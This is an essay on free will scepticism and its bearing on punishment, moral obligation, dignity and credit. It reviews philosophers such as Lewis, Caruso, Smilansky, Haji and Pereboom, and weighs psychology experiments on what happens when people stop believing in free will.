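C. S. Lewis attacked therapeutic views of punishment in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*. He argued that if we stop asking what an offender deserves, we can no longer ask whether his sentence is just. Experts would decide how long he needs treatment, and ordinary people would have no standing to object. Lewis also found it insulting to cure an adult against his will, as if he were a child who could not have known better. The American philosopher Herbert Morris went further in *Persons and Punishment*, arguing that people have a right to punishment because it takes their choices seriously, while treatment regards what they did as a symptom.

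Caruso's model answers part of Lewis's worry. Under it, no restriction may exceed what the danger requires, so a court can still tell the experts that they have gone too far. Caruso also says that rehabilitation should begin by reasoning with offenders, and that medical treatment should come later and with their consent. He opposes forced chemical castration of sex offenders.

Caruso's other answer is that respect doesn't depend on desert. The philosopher Benjamin Vilhauer distinguishes what a person can claim because of his actions from what he can claim simply because he is a person. A sceptic who gives up the first kind of claim can keep the second, including the claim not to be humiliated. Caruso tests this with a case from a psychology experiment. A man beat someone to death, but after two years in prison he will almost certainly never do it again, and keeping him longer would deter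 nobody. Caruso would release him, and doubts that holding him for another decade would honour his dignity.

Many people will find two years shockingly short for a killing, and the victim's family may feel that the state has treated his life as worth little. A sceptic needs another way to show that the death mattered, such as a public hearing at which the killer has to face what he did.

Morris's objection is harder to answer with the comparison to disease alone. Unlike a typhoid carrier, a killer acted for reasons he can be asked to justify, and a state that only assessed his risk would be ignoring this. Pereboom's account of blame as protest fills this gap, because protesting to someone means treating him as a person who can understand why he was wrong and do better. A prison that confined people humanely and never asked them to answer for their crimes would deserve Morris's criticism,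 but sceptics have no reason to run prisons that way.

### Smilansky's comfortable prisons

The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks free will sceptics have underestimated what they would owe to prisoners. If prisoners don't deserve their confinement, they are making a great sacrifice for everyone else's safety, and the rest of us should compensate them. Smilansky argues that prisons would therefore have to be extremely pleasant, which he calls "funishment". It would be ruinously expensive and would hardly deter anyone. More people would commit crimes, so the state would have to build more of these prisons.

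The comparison with quarantine suggests that prisoners are owed something more modest. People in quarantine are owed decent conditions, medical care and perhaps their lost wages, and during the Covid-19 pandemic several governments paid people who had to isolate. Few people thought that fairness required luxury. The principle of normality sets a similar standard for prisons. Smilansky could reply that 15 years in prison is a much greater sacrifice than a few weeks of isolation, and he would be right that people serving longer sentences are owed more.

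It is less clear that compensating detainees this way would ruin deterrence. Most people would hate to lose their families, their work and their freedom to leave, even if the prison were comfortable. Such a prison might tempt someone who is homeless and hungry, but this is a reason to house and feed people before they commit crimes, which Caruso wants the state to do anyway. Smilansky's argument shows that humane detention would cost more than sceptics sometimes admit, but not that it would be self-defeating.

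### Greene and Cohen's prediction

In 2004 Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted that science would persuade societies to give up retribution. In their paper *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, they wrote that existing legal doctrine can in principle accommodate whatever neuroscientists discover, but that neuroscience will probably transform the law anyway.

Course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2019* (2019) explain how neuroscience could change both "nothing" and "everything" about the law. The law requires only that an offender was capable of rational behaviour, and a person can have this capacity even if her actions have physical causes. So neuroscience changes "nothing" in the law's official assumptions. But Greene and Cohen think people accept this test because they picture a rational person as a mind separate from her brain. They predict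 that as neuroscientists explain more behaviour by physical causes, people will give up this picture and, with it, the belief that anyone freely chooses to do wrong. People would then judge punishment by its consequences, which would change "everything".

This is a prediction about psychology. *The Soul of the Law*, an essay on naturalism.org, sides with Greene and Cohen and holds that if we gave up the idea that something besides the brain is in charge, we would have to rethink blame and punishment. Raymond Tallis, who thinks a brain is not enough for a mind, agrees that our attitudes to punishment might have to change if our brains were in charge. But people could respond differently. They might learn that decisions are brain processes and still keep the law's test of rationality, because they conclude, as many compatibilists do, that some brains make decisions rationally and others don't.

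So far American law has not moved in the direction Greene and Cohen expected. Caruso reported in 2018 that the American Law Institute had recently revised the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model laws, to make desert the dominant principle in sentencing. The US Supreme Court did cite brain research in *Graham v. Florida* (2010) and *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), when it limited sentences of life without parole for offenders under 18. But the Court reasoned that adolescents are less culpable than adults because their brains are still developing, which partly excuses young offenders without reducing the blame placed on adults.

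## What happens when people doubt free will

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen expected that people who stopped believing in free will would punish more humanely. Saul Smilansky expects such people to behave worse. Psychologists have tested these predictions, mostly by giving people a short text arguing against free will and watching what they do next.

### Smilansky's useful illusion

Smilansky's *illusionism about free will* is the view that belief in libertarian free will is false but socially valuable. He agrees with the sceptics that nobody has ultimate control over the kind of person she becomes, but he also agrees with the compatibilists that ordinary rational control still matters. He would therefore treat the nurse who skipped the dose check to leave early differently from a nurse who had a seizure.

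Smilansky doubts that such distinctions are enough to keep people moral. In passages that Tom Clark quotes in *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?*, a reply on naturalism.org, Smilansky grants that "the justification for these values does not require libertarian free will", but he fears that people would stop living by those values if they fully absorbed the truth. We often want wrongdoers to feel guilty and to see that they deserve their punishment, and Smilansky thinks they are unlikely to do so if they believe that nothing else could have happened.

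Smilansky also worries that people will expect to be excused. If the nurse knows that everyone will later agree she couldn't have helped what she did, she has less reason to make an effort now. Defenders of forward-looking responsibility can answer that she will still have to face the patient and retrain. But they will also tell her that she doesn't deserve blame, and Smilansky thinks the prospect of deserved blame helps people resist temptation.

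Clark agrees that libertarian free will doesn't exist, but thinks people would be better off knowing this. He suggests that humans evolved to resent injuries and value cooperation, and that these instincts produce the belief in free will rather than depend on it. If so, people could keep the instincts without the belief. He also thinks the belief is harmful because it encourages harsh punishment and makes extreme inequality look deserved.

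Clark is less convincing on fairness. Smilansky says that punishing someone who did not ultimately make himself a criminal is in one way unjust. Clark replies that we shouldn't judge a practice by a standard nobody could ever meet. Yet he uses the same standard when he says that people don't deserve retribution because they don't create themselves. His best point is that Smilansky's claim about how people would react is factual and needs evidence. Clark's own evidence is that people he has talked to quickly see that not everything is permitted, which he admits is hardly definitive.

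### Whether a humanist could take the wager

If Smilansky is right about the facts, humanists would have to choose between telling the truth about free will and encouraging the conduct they value.

William Edwards, a Welsh writer, compared belief in free will to Pascal's wager in Quillette's *The Academic Quarrel over Determinism* (2019). Pascal argued that we should believe in God because we lose little if we are wrong and gain eternal life if we are right. Edwards said that people who believe in free will tend to have better mental health and behave more ethically, and that so much about the universe is unknown that "any professional gambler worth their salt" should bet on free will.

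The atheist biologist Jerry Coyne replied in Quillette's *Why We Shouldn't Bet on Having Free Will* (2019). He said the evidence for these benefits is contradictory, and that he could no more make himself believe in free will "than a tiger could force itself to turn vegetarian". He also said a commitment to truth rules out accepting an illusion for its benefits.

The comparison with Pascal has a further problem. Pascal's believer wins only if God exists, so the bet depends on the chance that he does. The mental and moral benefits that Edwards cites would come from *believing* in free will, whether or not anyone has it. They give people a reason to want the belief, but they don't make it more likely to be true. Being wrong would also do more harm than in Pascal's version, and the harm may fall on other people. If nobody has basic desert, a society that bets on free will may imprison people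 for decades because it wrongly thinks they deserve it.

Coyne's point about the tiger is weaker than it looks because most people already believe in free will and don't have to force themselves to. They could keep believing in it by not looking into the question. His appeal to truth applies to them too, because someone who avoids evidence to protect a comforting belief isn't following the evidence.

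*The ethics of belief*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes *epistemic* reasons for a belief, which bear on whether it is true, from *pragmatic* reasons, which bear on the believer's goals. The American philosopher William James thought we may sometimes believe for pragmatic reasons, while the English mathematician W. K. Clifford thought this was morally wrong. Most humanists will side with Clifford, since they criticise religious believers for accepting comfort in place of evidence. A humanist can still accept a finding that a false belief makes people kinder. She might even choose not to discuss free will with someone who is relying on belief in his own willpower to recover from an addiction. But a general policy of hiding the truth from adults would conflict with her view that people should think for themselves.

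The philosopher Ben Burgis, in Quillette's *In Defense of Compatibilism* (2019), objected that Edwards and Coyne both assume that human agency and determinism are incompatible. If compatibilism is true, people don't have to choose between moral responsibility and evidence. Edwards took up this suggestion in Quillette's *Against Determinism*. After finding 65 relevant studies, he concluded that people are better off believing in either libertarian free will or the kind of compatibilism they tend to favour. This weakens the case for preserving an illusion, because people could get the same benefits from a belief that may well be true.

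Coyne was not persuaded. In *More squabbling about free will in Quillette* (2019), he repeated that it is hard to believe something you have rejected. Secular writers were still arguing about this in 2026, when Michael Shermer defended compatibilism against Coyne in *Free Will, Determinism, and Compatibilism*.

### The first experiments

In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported evidence that seemed to support Smilansky. In one experiment, some participants read a passage arguing against free will from *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, by the biologist Francis Crick. Others read a passage from the same book that doesn't mention free will. In a second experiment, participants read and thought about a series of statements for or against free will. In both experiments, those who had read arguments against free will believed in it less afterwards and cheated more on a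 test.

The following year Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that such texts also make people less helpful and more aggressive. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will* (Genschow, 2023) describes the two studies of helping. In the first, 64 people read 15 sentences about free will, about determinism or about neither, and then rated how likely they were to help in six imaginary situations. The determinism group was less willing to help than the other two. In the second, 52 people reported their belief in free will and how many hours they would give to a person in need. Believers offered more time, even after the researchers controlled for mood.

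The samples are small, and the participants in both studies of helping only said what they would do. The second study also shows only a correlation, because the researchers did not try to change anyone's beliefs.

### Repeating the experiments

When other researchers repeated Vohs and Schooler's first experiment in 2015, they found no effect on cheating. This may have been because their text was too hard to understand and their questions about free will were unreliable. *Many Labs 5* tested this explanation with 621 people. Some took part in a close replication, and others read an easier text and answered better questions. The researchers published their study plan before collecting data, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the most interesting result.

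The replication's results are consistent with no effect on cheating or a small one, but not a large one. The estimated effect was 0.076, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.082 to 0.22. These figures are the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large.

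However, the passage also barely changed people's belief in free will, with an effect of 0.064. The experiment therefore shows that reading the passage does not reliably make people cheat, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if people actually lost their belief. The same study also found that participants who believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat, which is more useful for answering that question.

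Damien Crone and Neil Levy looked for the same link in four online studies with 921 people. In the tasks described in Medical Xpress' *You don't need to believe in free will* (2018), participants could give some or all of a bonus payment to charity. In three of the studies, they also reported the result of a die roll that nobody else saw, and some results paid more than others. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but too many high-paying rolls in a group would show that some of its members had.

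Crone and Levy found no correlation between belief in free will and either generosity or honesty. In a passage quoted by the British Psychological Society, they see "good reason to doubt" that such beliefs matter much to everyday moral behaviour. They do not rule out a link in particular circumstances. Their studies have an advantage over Baumeister's work on helping because participants lost something by giving money away or reporting a die roll honestly.

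One small experiment pointed the other way. In *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*, Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues (2017) studied 40 people in same-sex pairs who took turns giving each other painful electric shocks. The person in control had 60 chances to give a shock and earned five cents for each shock they gave. The researchers expected people who had read Crick's case against free will to give more shocks, but these readers gave an average of 31, compared with 41 among people who had read the neutral passage.

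Only the women showed this difference, and there were just ten pairs of women. People also tended to repay the shocks they had received, so one generous or vindictive person could affect the results for both members of a pair. The reported effect size for women is 6.55, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 3, which is still implausibly large. The experiment is interesting because the shocks were real, but it is weak evidence that doubting free will makes people kinder.

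### Pooling 145 experiments

Oliver Genschow and other psychologists then combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in a meta-analysis. Including unpublished experiments was important because journals are more likely to print a surprising effect than a failure to find one.

The table gives the average effects of texts, statements and videos arguing against free will. A plus sign means people scored higher after seeing them. Less helpful behaviour counts as antisocial.

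| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | +0.17 | +0.09 to +0.24 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | +0.33 | +0.11 to +0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | +0.39 | −0.12 to +0.91 |
| Conformity | 6 | +0.26 | −0.16 to +0.68 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to +0.07 |

Reading a text that argues against free will weakens people's stated belief in it, but only slightly. If you picked one person at random who had read such a text and one who had not, the person who had read it would report the weaker belief about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

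The evidence that the texts also make people behave worse is weak. Smaller experiments tended to find effects on behaviour while larger ones tended to find none, as we would expect if small experiments that found no effect went unpublished. When the researchers corrected for this pattern, the estimated effects on antisocial behaviour, cheating, conformity and punishment all fell to zero. The corrections for the last three are rough because they rely on so few experiments.

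In a separate test, the researchers looked at 49 experiments on outcomes ranging from gratitude to prejudice. They found weak signs of at least one real effect, but in the main analysis these signs disappeared when they removed a single result. They concluded that there is not enough evidence that the texts affect behaviour, but they did not rule out an effect.

This counts against Smilansky's prediction, but it doesn't support Greene and Cohen either. The experiments give no good evidence that reading a text against free will makes people less keen to punish. In another study, professional judges who read such a text believed less in free will afterwards, but reading it did not affect their judgments.

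Later work mostly fits this picture. *The impact of free will beliefs on implicit learning* reports that the text changed people's beliefs but had no detectable effect on how well they picked up patterns without trying to. One effect has been replicated, though. Genschow, Rigoni and Brass (2017), in *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior*, found that people who had read a text against free will were less inclined to attribute other people's behavior to their character. The replication, by a later team, found an effect of about 0.14. If the effect carries over to a hospital, a ward manager who doubts free will might be slightly quicker to ask about the rota before deciding that a nurse is careless.

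### What the passages change

Even a reliable effect on behaviour would be hard to interpret, because the texts change several beliefs at once. Crick's passage treats people as bundles of neurons, so a reader may begin to doubt that she has a soul. In the meta-analysis, the texts had an effect of 0.29 on belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, and 0.25 on belief in free will, as measured by one standard questionnaire. On another questionnaire, readers' belief in both fate and determinism grew stronger.

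A student who cheats after reading Crick may have confused determinism with fatalism and decided that effort is pointless. If so, a better explanation of determinism might remove the effect.

Genschow examined the role of dualism in five correlational studies with 1,467 people. In the first, with 355 people, willingness to help correlated at 0.13 with belief in free will and at 0.26 with belief in dualism, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. When he analyzed all the beliefs and people's mood together, only belief in dualism still predicted willingness to help. He concluded that belief in dualism is the best predictor.

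The link between helping and dualism, the belief in a separate soul, is uneven across the studies. Such a link might seem worse for humanists than one with free will, because they reject the idea of a soul and could hardly recommend believing in one. In the fourth study, neither belief had much connection with helping. In the fifth, belief in determinism had a correlation of 0.61 with helping, slightly higher than dualism's 0.58. It is hard to see why determinism and belief in a soul would both make people helpful, so some participants may have given high ratings to everything.

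Religion may also explain part of the link between dualism and willingness to help. In the one study where Genschow lists a measure of religiosity, religious people were much more likely to be dualists. If they are also more willing to help, the reason could be their congregation or habits rather than their dualism. None of these correlations shows that someone who stopped believing in a soul would become less helpful.

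### Forgiveness and punishment

Most early experimenters looked for bad conduct. Two more recent experiments tested how doubting free will affects hatred and shame. One of the researchers describes them in Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (August 2026).

In the first experiment, 260 people wrote about a time they had hurt someone. Those who read arguments against free will forgave themselves more than those who read that humans have free will. In the second, 262 people wrote about a time someone had hurt them. Those who read the arguments against free will were more forgiving and felt less hatred. In both experiments, people still said that the wrongdoer was responsible and at fault, and that people should try not to cause harm.

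This looks much like what Derk Pereboom hopes for, a way of holding people to account without wanting them to suffer. The participants were thinking about real events in their own lives, not invented criminals. But in the first experiment, at least, the comparison group read a text *in favour* of free will. That text may have made its readers harsher, even if the sceptical text had no effect. A neutral text would have helped to separate the effects of the two.

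It is also unclear what these people came to believe. Someone who says something was her own fault may mean only that she did it and should do better, which a free will sceptic can accept. Or she may still think she deserves blame, in which case the arguments softened her feelings without changing her view of responsibility.

Forgiving oneself more easily isn't always an improvement. A nurse who skips a check may be unable to work if she can't stop reproaching herself, but if she forgives herself too quickly, she may skip the next one too. The researcher accepts that too much self-forgiveness could weaken people's motivation to change. Testing this would require tracking what people do after they forgive themselves.

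Walton, Kirkland and Bastian's *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* reports a survey of 8,917 people. Participants read about everyday wrongs, such as lying or selfishness, and rated from one to seven how much each wrongdoer deserved punishment. Those who believed more strongly in free will tended to give higher ratings. An earlier version of the paper, *Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries*, also reports that countries with stronger average belief had more support for the death penalty and higher imprisonment rates.

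*Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (Martin, Rigoni and Vohs, 2017) found a link between belief in free will and support for punishment in survey data from 46 countries, so the link appears well beyond American students. But this is a correlation, and the belief may not cause the support. People who want wrongdoers to suffer may believe in free will because it justifies what they want. Religious and conservative people are more likely to believe in free will, and those outlooks could also affect their views on punishment.

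Part of the link may also come from what people mean by "free will". When ordinary people say they believe in it, they partly mean that people are responsible for what they do, so it is unsurprising that they also think a liar deserves punishment. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, because countries that differ in average belief also differ in crime, wealth and political history.

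### Belief and happiness

*Are Free Will Believers Happier?* (2026) links belief in free will to greater happiness, although one might expect sceptics to be happier because they feel less shame. In its first study, 429 people in Germany answered questions on their phones up to five times a day for six days. Each extra point of belief in free will, on a seven-point scale, went with 15 per cent higher odds of feeling good at a given moment, after the researchers allowed for self-control, life satisfaction, religion, politics and several other differences. A second study, of 952 people in five European countries during the 2024 European football championship, also found that believers felt happier from day to day.

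These results are correlations too. Believing that you can choose may be pleasant, but it may also be easier to believe in free will when your life is going well and your choices usually work out.

A third study was an experiment with 1,053 people. *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that encouraging the belief may increase positive feelings. On a seven-point scale, the group that read material in favour of free will averaged 5.20 and the group that read material against it averaged 3.25, a large difference of 1.77 standard deviations.

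I think the design explains most of this. The researchers asked people to imagine that the text was true and to choose statements that applied to their own lives. One statement said that the person could override the influence of genes and environment or, in the other group, that she could not. Participants then described an experience that fitted each statement and rated how they had felt after it. Someone who has just recalled failing to control herself will naturally report that she felt bad. Her rating reflects the memory she chose rather than the effect of a belief on her mood. The researchers also checked whether people had understood what the text said about free will, but not whether they believed it.

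### Why a short text cannot stand in for a sceptical society

The participants in these experiments had believed in free will for most of their lives and had learned to feel guilt and keep promises among people who believed in it too. A few minutes of reading is unlikely to undo that. In the meta-analysis, the effect on belief was already smaller when researchers measured it at the end of the session rather than immediately.

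*Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026) examines whether the change in belief lasts after people read such a text. Participants sometimes guess what researchers want and answer accordingly, so in the third experiment the researchers kept them from connecting the later questions about free will with the earlier session in which they had read the text. The researchers found no lasting effect on belief. Some of the changes in earlier experiments may therefore have reflected what participants thought they were supposed to say.

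Laboratory experiments change one person's opinion for an hour and leave her upbringing, her workplace and the law as they were, so their failure to find worse behaviour doesn't show that a society of sceptics would be safe. Children who never learned that wrongdoers deserve blame might grow up to be less careful, as Smilansky fears, or with better ways of criticising one another, as Pereboom hopes, and the experiments test neither possibility.

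Studying people who already doubt free will avoids the problem of short texts, but these sceptics grew up, and still live, among people who believe in it. Crone and Levy's results suggest that individual sceptics are no less honest than other people. We can't infer from these results what would happen if courts, schools and parents all became sceptical.

Smilansky argues that every known society has held people responsible, so abolishing the practice would be an enormous gamble. The nearest thing to evidence from real institutions comes from countries that punish less harshly. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment* (2026) compares 98 people in Norway, 115 in Sweden and 115 in Britain. The Norwegians and Swedes believed less in free will, on average, and chose milder sentences for an imaginary crime. But the samples are small, Norway and Sweden are not societies of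 free will sceptics, and living with a humane prison system may shape people's beliefs as much as their beliefs shape the system.

Sceptics can reduce the risk by changing one practice at a time. A hospital could stop blaming nurses for missed checks, while still questioning and retraining them, and compare the number of patient injuries before and after. If injuries rose, it could reverse the change.

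## Obligation, dignity and credit without libertarian free will

A hospital that stopped blaming nurses for missed checks would still tell them that they ought to make the checks. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji argues that determinism threatens this obligation as much as it threatens blame. If he is right, a humanist who gives up libertarian free will can't simply say that a nurse who missed a check did wrong but doesn't deserve to suffer for it.

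### Whether the nurse ought to have checked

Haji relies on two principles. One, often credited to Immanuel Kant, is that "ought" implies "can". If the only copy of a prescription is in a locked office and nobody has the key, the nurse can't have a duty to read it. The other is that an act is wrong if and only if the person ought not to do it. For the nurse who skipped the check to leave early, the argument runs roughly as follows:

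1. The nurse ought to have checked the dose only if she could have checked it.
2. If determinism is true, she could not have checked it, because the past and the laws of nature led her to skip it.
3. So if determinism is true, it is false that she ought to have checked it.
4. Skipping the check was wrong only if she ought to have made it.
5. So if determinism is true, skipping the check was not wrong.

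The same reasoning applies to every lie and every murder. In a review of Haji's *Obligation and Responsibility*, Pereboom (2024) grants that the argument has considerable force, although he has long hoped to keep morality while giving up basic desert.

A careful colleague who did check the dose was clearly able to check it, so nothing in these steps removes her duty. Elzein (2020), in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, points out that to remove it Haji also needs the principle that "ought" implies "able not to". Elzein and Pernu rejected this principle for beliefs, and it looks no better for actions. Elzein says she could not bring herself to saw off a healthy child's arms for any amount of money. It would be very odd to conclude that she has no duty to refrain, especially since the horror of the act may be what makes her unable to do it.

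Without the extra principle, determinism would imply that people have duties but never fail in them. Elzein argues that even this implication would make very little difference in practice. That seems right while a nurse is still deciding what to do, since she can't tell what the past has fixed. The argument is less convincing afterwards, when the hospital would have to tell the patient that nobody failed in a duty to him.

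Haji (2019) argues in *The obligation dilemma* that, whether or not determinism is true, there is some reason to doubt that anyone has moral obligations.

### What "can" and "ought" might mean

The simplest reply to Haji is that the nurse could have checked the dose, since she knew how and had done it many times. This is a *general ability*, like a sleeping cyclist's ability to ride a bike. But a general ability is not enough to give someone a duty. Pereboom imagines that you have promised to collect a friend from the airport and your car breaks down five miles away. You still know how to drive, but you no longer have a duty to be there.

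A compatibilist can appeal instead to a more specific ability. In another of Pereboom's examples, Mario, who speaks Italian and English, orders in English at an Italian restaurant in New York, though the menu is in both languages and the waiter is from Italy. If a friend says "You could have ordered in Italian!", that seems true, and it means that Mario not only knows Italian but had every opportunity to use it. The friend doesn't seem to mean that Mario could have ordered in Italian given exactly the same past. This is close to David Lewis's weak sense of ability.

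Haji objects that abilities range continuously from very general to very specific, so anyone who lets the past vary a little has no principled limit on how much it may vary. Pereboom answers that our judgements about particular cases, such as Mario's, can show how specific the ability has to be.

Elzein reports that Haji also argues that determinism takes away a person's *opportunity* to act otherwise, because anything that prevents her from using a skill is a barrier, even if it is inside her. This view would make duties too easy to escape. The nurse didn't read the chart because she cared more about leaving. If that counts as a lack of opportunity, people could lose their duties by ceasing to care about them. By contrast, a severe phobia of water may excuse someone from saving a drowning child because it would stop her however much she cared.

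The principle that "ought" implies "can" is meant to rule out unreasonable demands. The ward's demand was reasonable, since the chart was within reach and the nurse understood why it mattered. So duties seem to require only the weak but specific sense of "can", which is compatible with determinism. An incompatibilist will say that this sense is still too weak, because with everything exactly as it was, she was never going to meet the demand.

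Pereboom has proposed that even if the incompatibilist wins that dispute, another sense of "ought" would survive, which we use to recommend what would be best. We can say that a ward ought to have twice as many nurses without implying that anyone can hire them tonight. Likewise, "you ought to check the dose" could mean that checking would be best. Haji concedes that judgements of good and bad may still make sense if determinism is true. A recommendation is enough to guide the nurse on her next shift, but the patient may want more, because he thinks she *owed* him the check.

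Pereboom also holds that an act can be wrong even if the person had no obligation to avoid it. One of his examples, tax evasion, would still be legally wrong, but that shows little about morality. His other example is a psychopathic serial killer who cannot stop himself. Perhaps such a man has no obligation to refrain, but his killings are plausibly still wrong in some sense. Haji has to deny this, because his second principle says that an act is wrong if and only if the person has an obligation not to do it. It seems more reasonable to doubt the principle than to conclude that the killer did nothing wrong. But it remains difficult to say what this kind of wrongness requires of him.

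Free will sceptics need one of these replies as much as compatibilists do. Gregg Caruso, for example, says a state owes help to the people it confines. But if nobody has duties that they fail to meet, a state that neglects its prisoners does them no wrong. In *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness*, Haji argues that justifications of punishment that supposedly avoid blameworthiness fare no better than those that rely on it.

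### What secular theories of duty require

Humanists can't explain the nurse's duty as a divine command, but they have several other explanations, which require different amounts of freedom.

For a *consequentialist*, an act is right if nothing else the person could do would have better results. The nurse should check the dose because a few minutes of her evening matter much less than the harm she might prevent. This theory depends on the weak sense of "can", in which her options include what she would have done had she chosen differently. A consequentialist can compare those options even in a deterministic world. If her options were only those possible given the exact past, she would have just one in such a world, and everything anyone did would be right. The theory doesn't require basic desert or uncaused choices.

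*Contractualists* ground duties in what people can justify to one another. On the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. For example, patients could reasonably reject a principle that lets nurses skip checks when they want to get home. Whether the rejection is reasonable depends on what each side stands to lose, not on how a nurse's choice came about. A nurse must still be able to understand such principles and answer for what she does. Some sceptics about basic desert accept Scanlon's account of answerability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

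Kant thought moral obligation requires much more freedom than this. He thought the nurse should act only on a policy she could want everyone to follow, and should never treat her patient merely as a means. He also thought people are bound by this moral law only if they are *transcendentally free*, roughly, able to start a course of events that no earlier cause determines.

According to *Kant on Free Will* (Pereboom, 2026), Kant claimed only that the idea of this freedom is consistent, not that we can prove we have it or even that it is really possible. He thought our justification for believing in it is practical, because we need to believe that we have duties and are morally responsible. Pereboom agrees that the belief meets a minimal standard of credibility, but finds the practical reasons for it controversial.

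Humanists who reject practical reasons for believing in God should be just as cautious about practical reasons for believing in free will. They can keep Kant's test without his view of freedom. A nurse can ask herself whether she could want every nurse to skip checks, and the answer doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. Some modern Kantians, such as Christine Korsgaard, treat freedom as something we must assume when we decide what to do, and don't use it to explain how our actions come about.

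### Respect for people who cannot reason

The American philosopher Robert Nozick worried that without free will we would seem "merely the playthings of external forces", and that determinism would undercut our dignity. Tom Clark quotes this in *Free Will and Naturalism*, a reply to Corliss Lamont in the magazine The Humanist. Clark answers that humans are themselves among the forces at work in the world. He traces our dignity to our natural inclination to protect and nurture ourselves. That inclination may explain why people want respect, but not why others should give it to them.

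An account of dignity also has to cover people who are not healthy adults. Even if healthy adults make libertarian free choices, newborn babies do not, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. Yet hardly any humanist thinks it is acceptable to neglect or humiliate them. Someone who bases dignity on uncaused choice can give another reason to respect them, such as their ability to suffer. But that reason would also protect healthy adults, who can suffer too, even if nobody had libertarian free will.

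The capacity to reason is a more promising basis, but it also leaves people out. A newborn can't reason yet. She will probably learn to, but people don't usually get the standing that goes with a capacity before they have it, which is why medical students can't prescribe drugs. In any case, some people with profound disabilities will never acquire the capacity to reason.

Dignity based on the capacities to suffer and to care extends to almost everyone. A baby can be frightened and comforted, and a man who can't follow a simple argument may be devoted to his sister. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that the capacity to care is enough for full moral standing. Many animals can suffer, and some may care for others, so this view gives humanists stronger duties to animals than they have often recognised. People who are permanently unconscious are harder to include. We may owe them respect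 because of what they wanted when they were conscious, or because of those who love them, but neither reason covers every case.

Different kinds of respect can depend on different capacities. The duty not to hurt people depends mainly on their capacity to suffer, while the duty to let them make their own decisions depends on their capacity to understand those decisions. A surgeon therefore seeks consent from an adult patient, but from the parents of a newborn. Contractualists can similarly let someone else reject an unfair principle on the child's behalf. Neither duty depends on whether anyone's choices are uncaused.

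### Pride, gratitude and earned reward

Credit is harder to defend than respect, since people often claim it for being better than others at something. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner noticed that we tend to give people less credit when we can see what caused their behaviour. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 4*, he mentions television speakers who keep the prompter out of sight and lecturers who glance at their notes secretly. A student protests if we tell him an answer he already knows, because we have taken away the credit for knowing it. Skinner thought that as scientists explain more behaviour, the achievements for which a person can take credit "seem to approach zero".

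His examples don't show this. Viewers who notice the prompter think less of the speaker because they had assumed she could remember the whole speech. They have discovered that she may lack that ability, not merely that her performance had a cause. If they had learned instead that she remembered the speech because of years of practice, they might have admired her more.

A free will sceptic's better argument is that the persistence to practise for years is also a matter of luck. If so, it is hard to see why the speaker deserves to be better off than others simply because she worked harder.

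A speaker without libertarian free will can still be pleased with her speech and regard it as her own achievement, but she has less reason to look down on people who could not have given it. Paul Breer, whom Clark quotes, predicts that humility, patience and forgiveness will arise spontaneously once people stop seeing themselves as the ultimate causes of what they do. Clark accepts that Breer's claims need testing.

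Haji thinks that gratitude is also at risk. According to Pereboom's review of *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, Haji argues that gratitude and forgiveness depend on people having alternatives. Suppose a nurse stays after her shift to comfort a frightened patient. He is grateful because she cared about him, and finding out that she learned kindness from her mother wouldn't make her kindness any less her own. If he becomes a sceptic about free will, he may stop thinking that she deserves a reward in the basic sense, but he can still be glad of what she did, thank her and want to do something for her in return.

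If the hospital promised to pay the nurse for those two hours, it should, however she came to be the kind of person who stays. The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished what people are entitled to under fair rules from what they deserve before there are any rules. He thought nobody deserves their natural talents, or the fortunate circumstances that help them develop a character capable of great effort. On this view, the nurse is still entitled to her wages, but how high they should be remains open. If a surgeon's talent is a matter of luck, the hospital needs another reason to pay her five times as much as the nurse, such as her long training or a shortage of surgeons.

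### Lamont, Skinner and Bishop

Non-religious writers were arguing about these questions long before brain scans existed. Cohen (1919), in *Determinism or Free-Will?*, a revised edition of a book from a British freethought press, discussed the "alleged consequences" of determinism. The American Humanist Association has since honoured people on different sides of the argument. Its *Annual Humanist Awardees* lists Skinner as Humanist of the Year for 1972, Lamont for 1977 and the compatibilist Daniel Dennett for 2004. The association gives its awards for advancing humanist values, so they don't commit it to any theory of free will, and it says that some past choices would not hold up today. Still, it honoured Skinner a year after he published a book against what Lamont considered a central principle of humanism.

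David Bishop, an independent scholar whose essay appears on the association's website, rejects both men's views. The three would change humanism in different ways:

| Humanist | Keeps | Revises | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamont | Free choice, scientific method and an ethics of the common good | The reach of causal laws, which he says leave room for chance | Determinism about everything |
| Skinner | Concern for humanity's future and individual achievement | Praise and blame, which he treats as ways of shaping behaviour | The autonomous "inner man" |
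| Bishop | Moral responsibility and the rejection of miracles | Free will, which he treats as a matter of degree | The view that only physical things are real |

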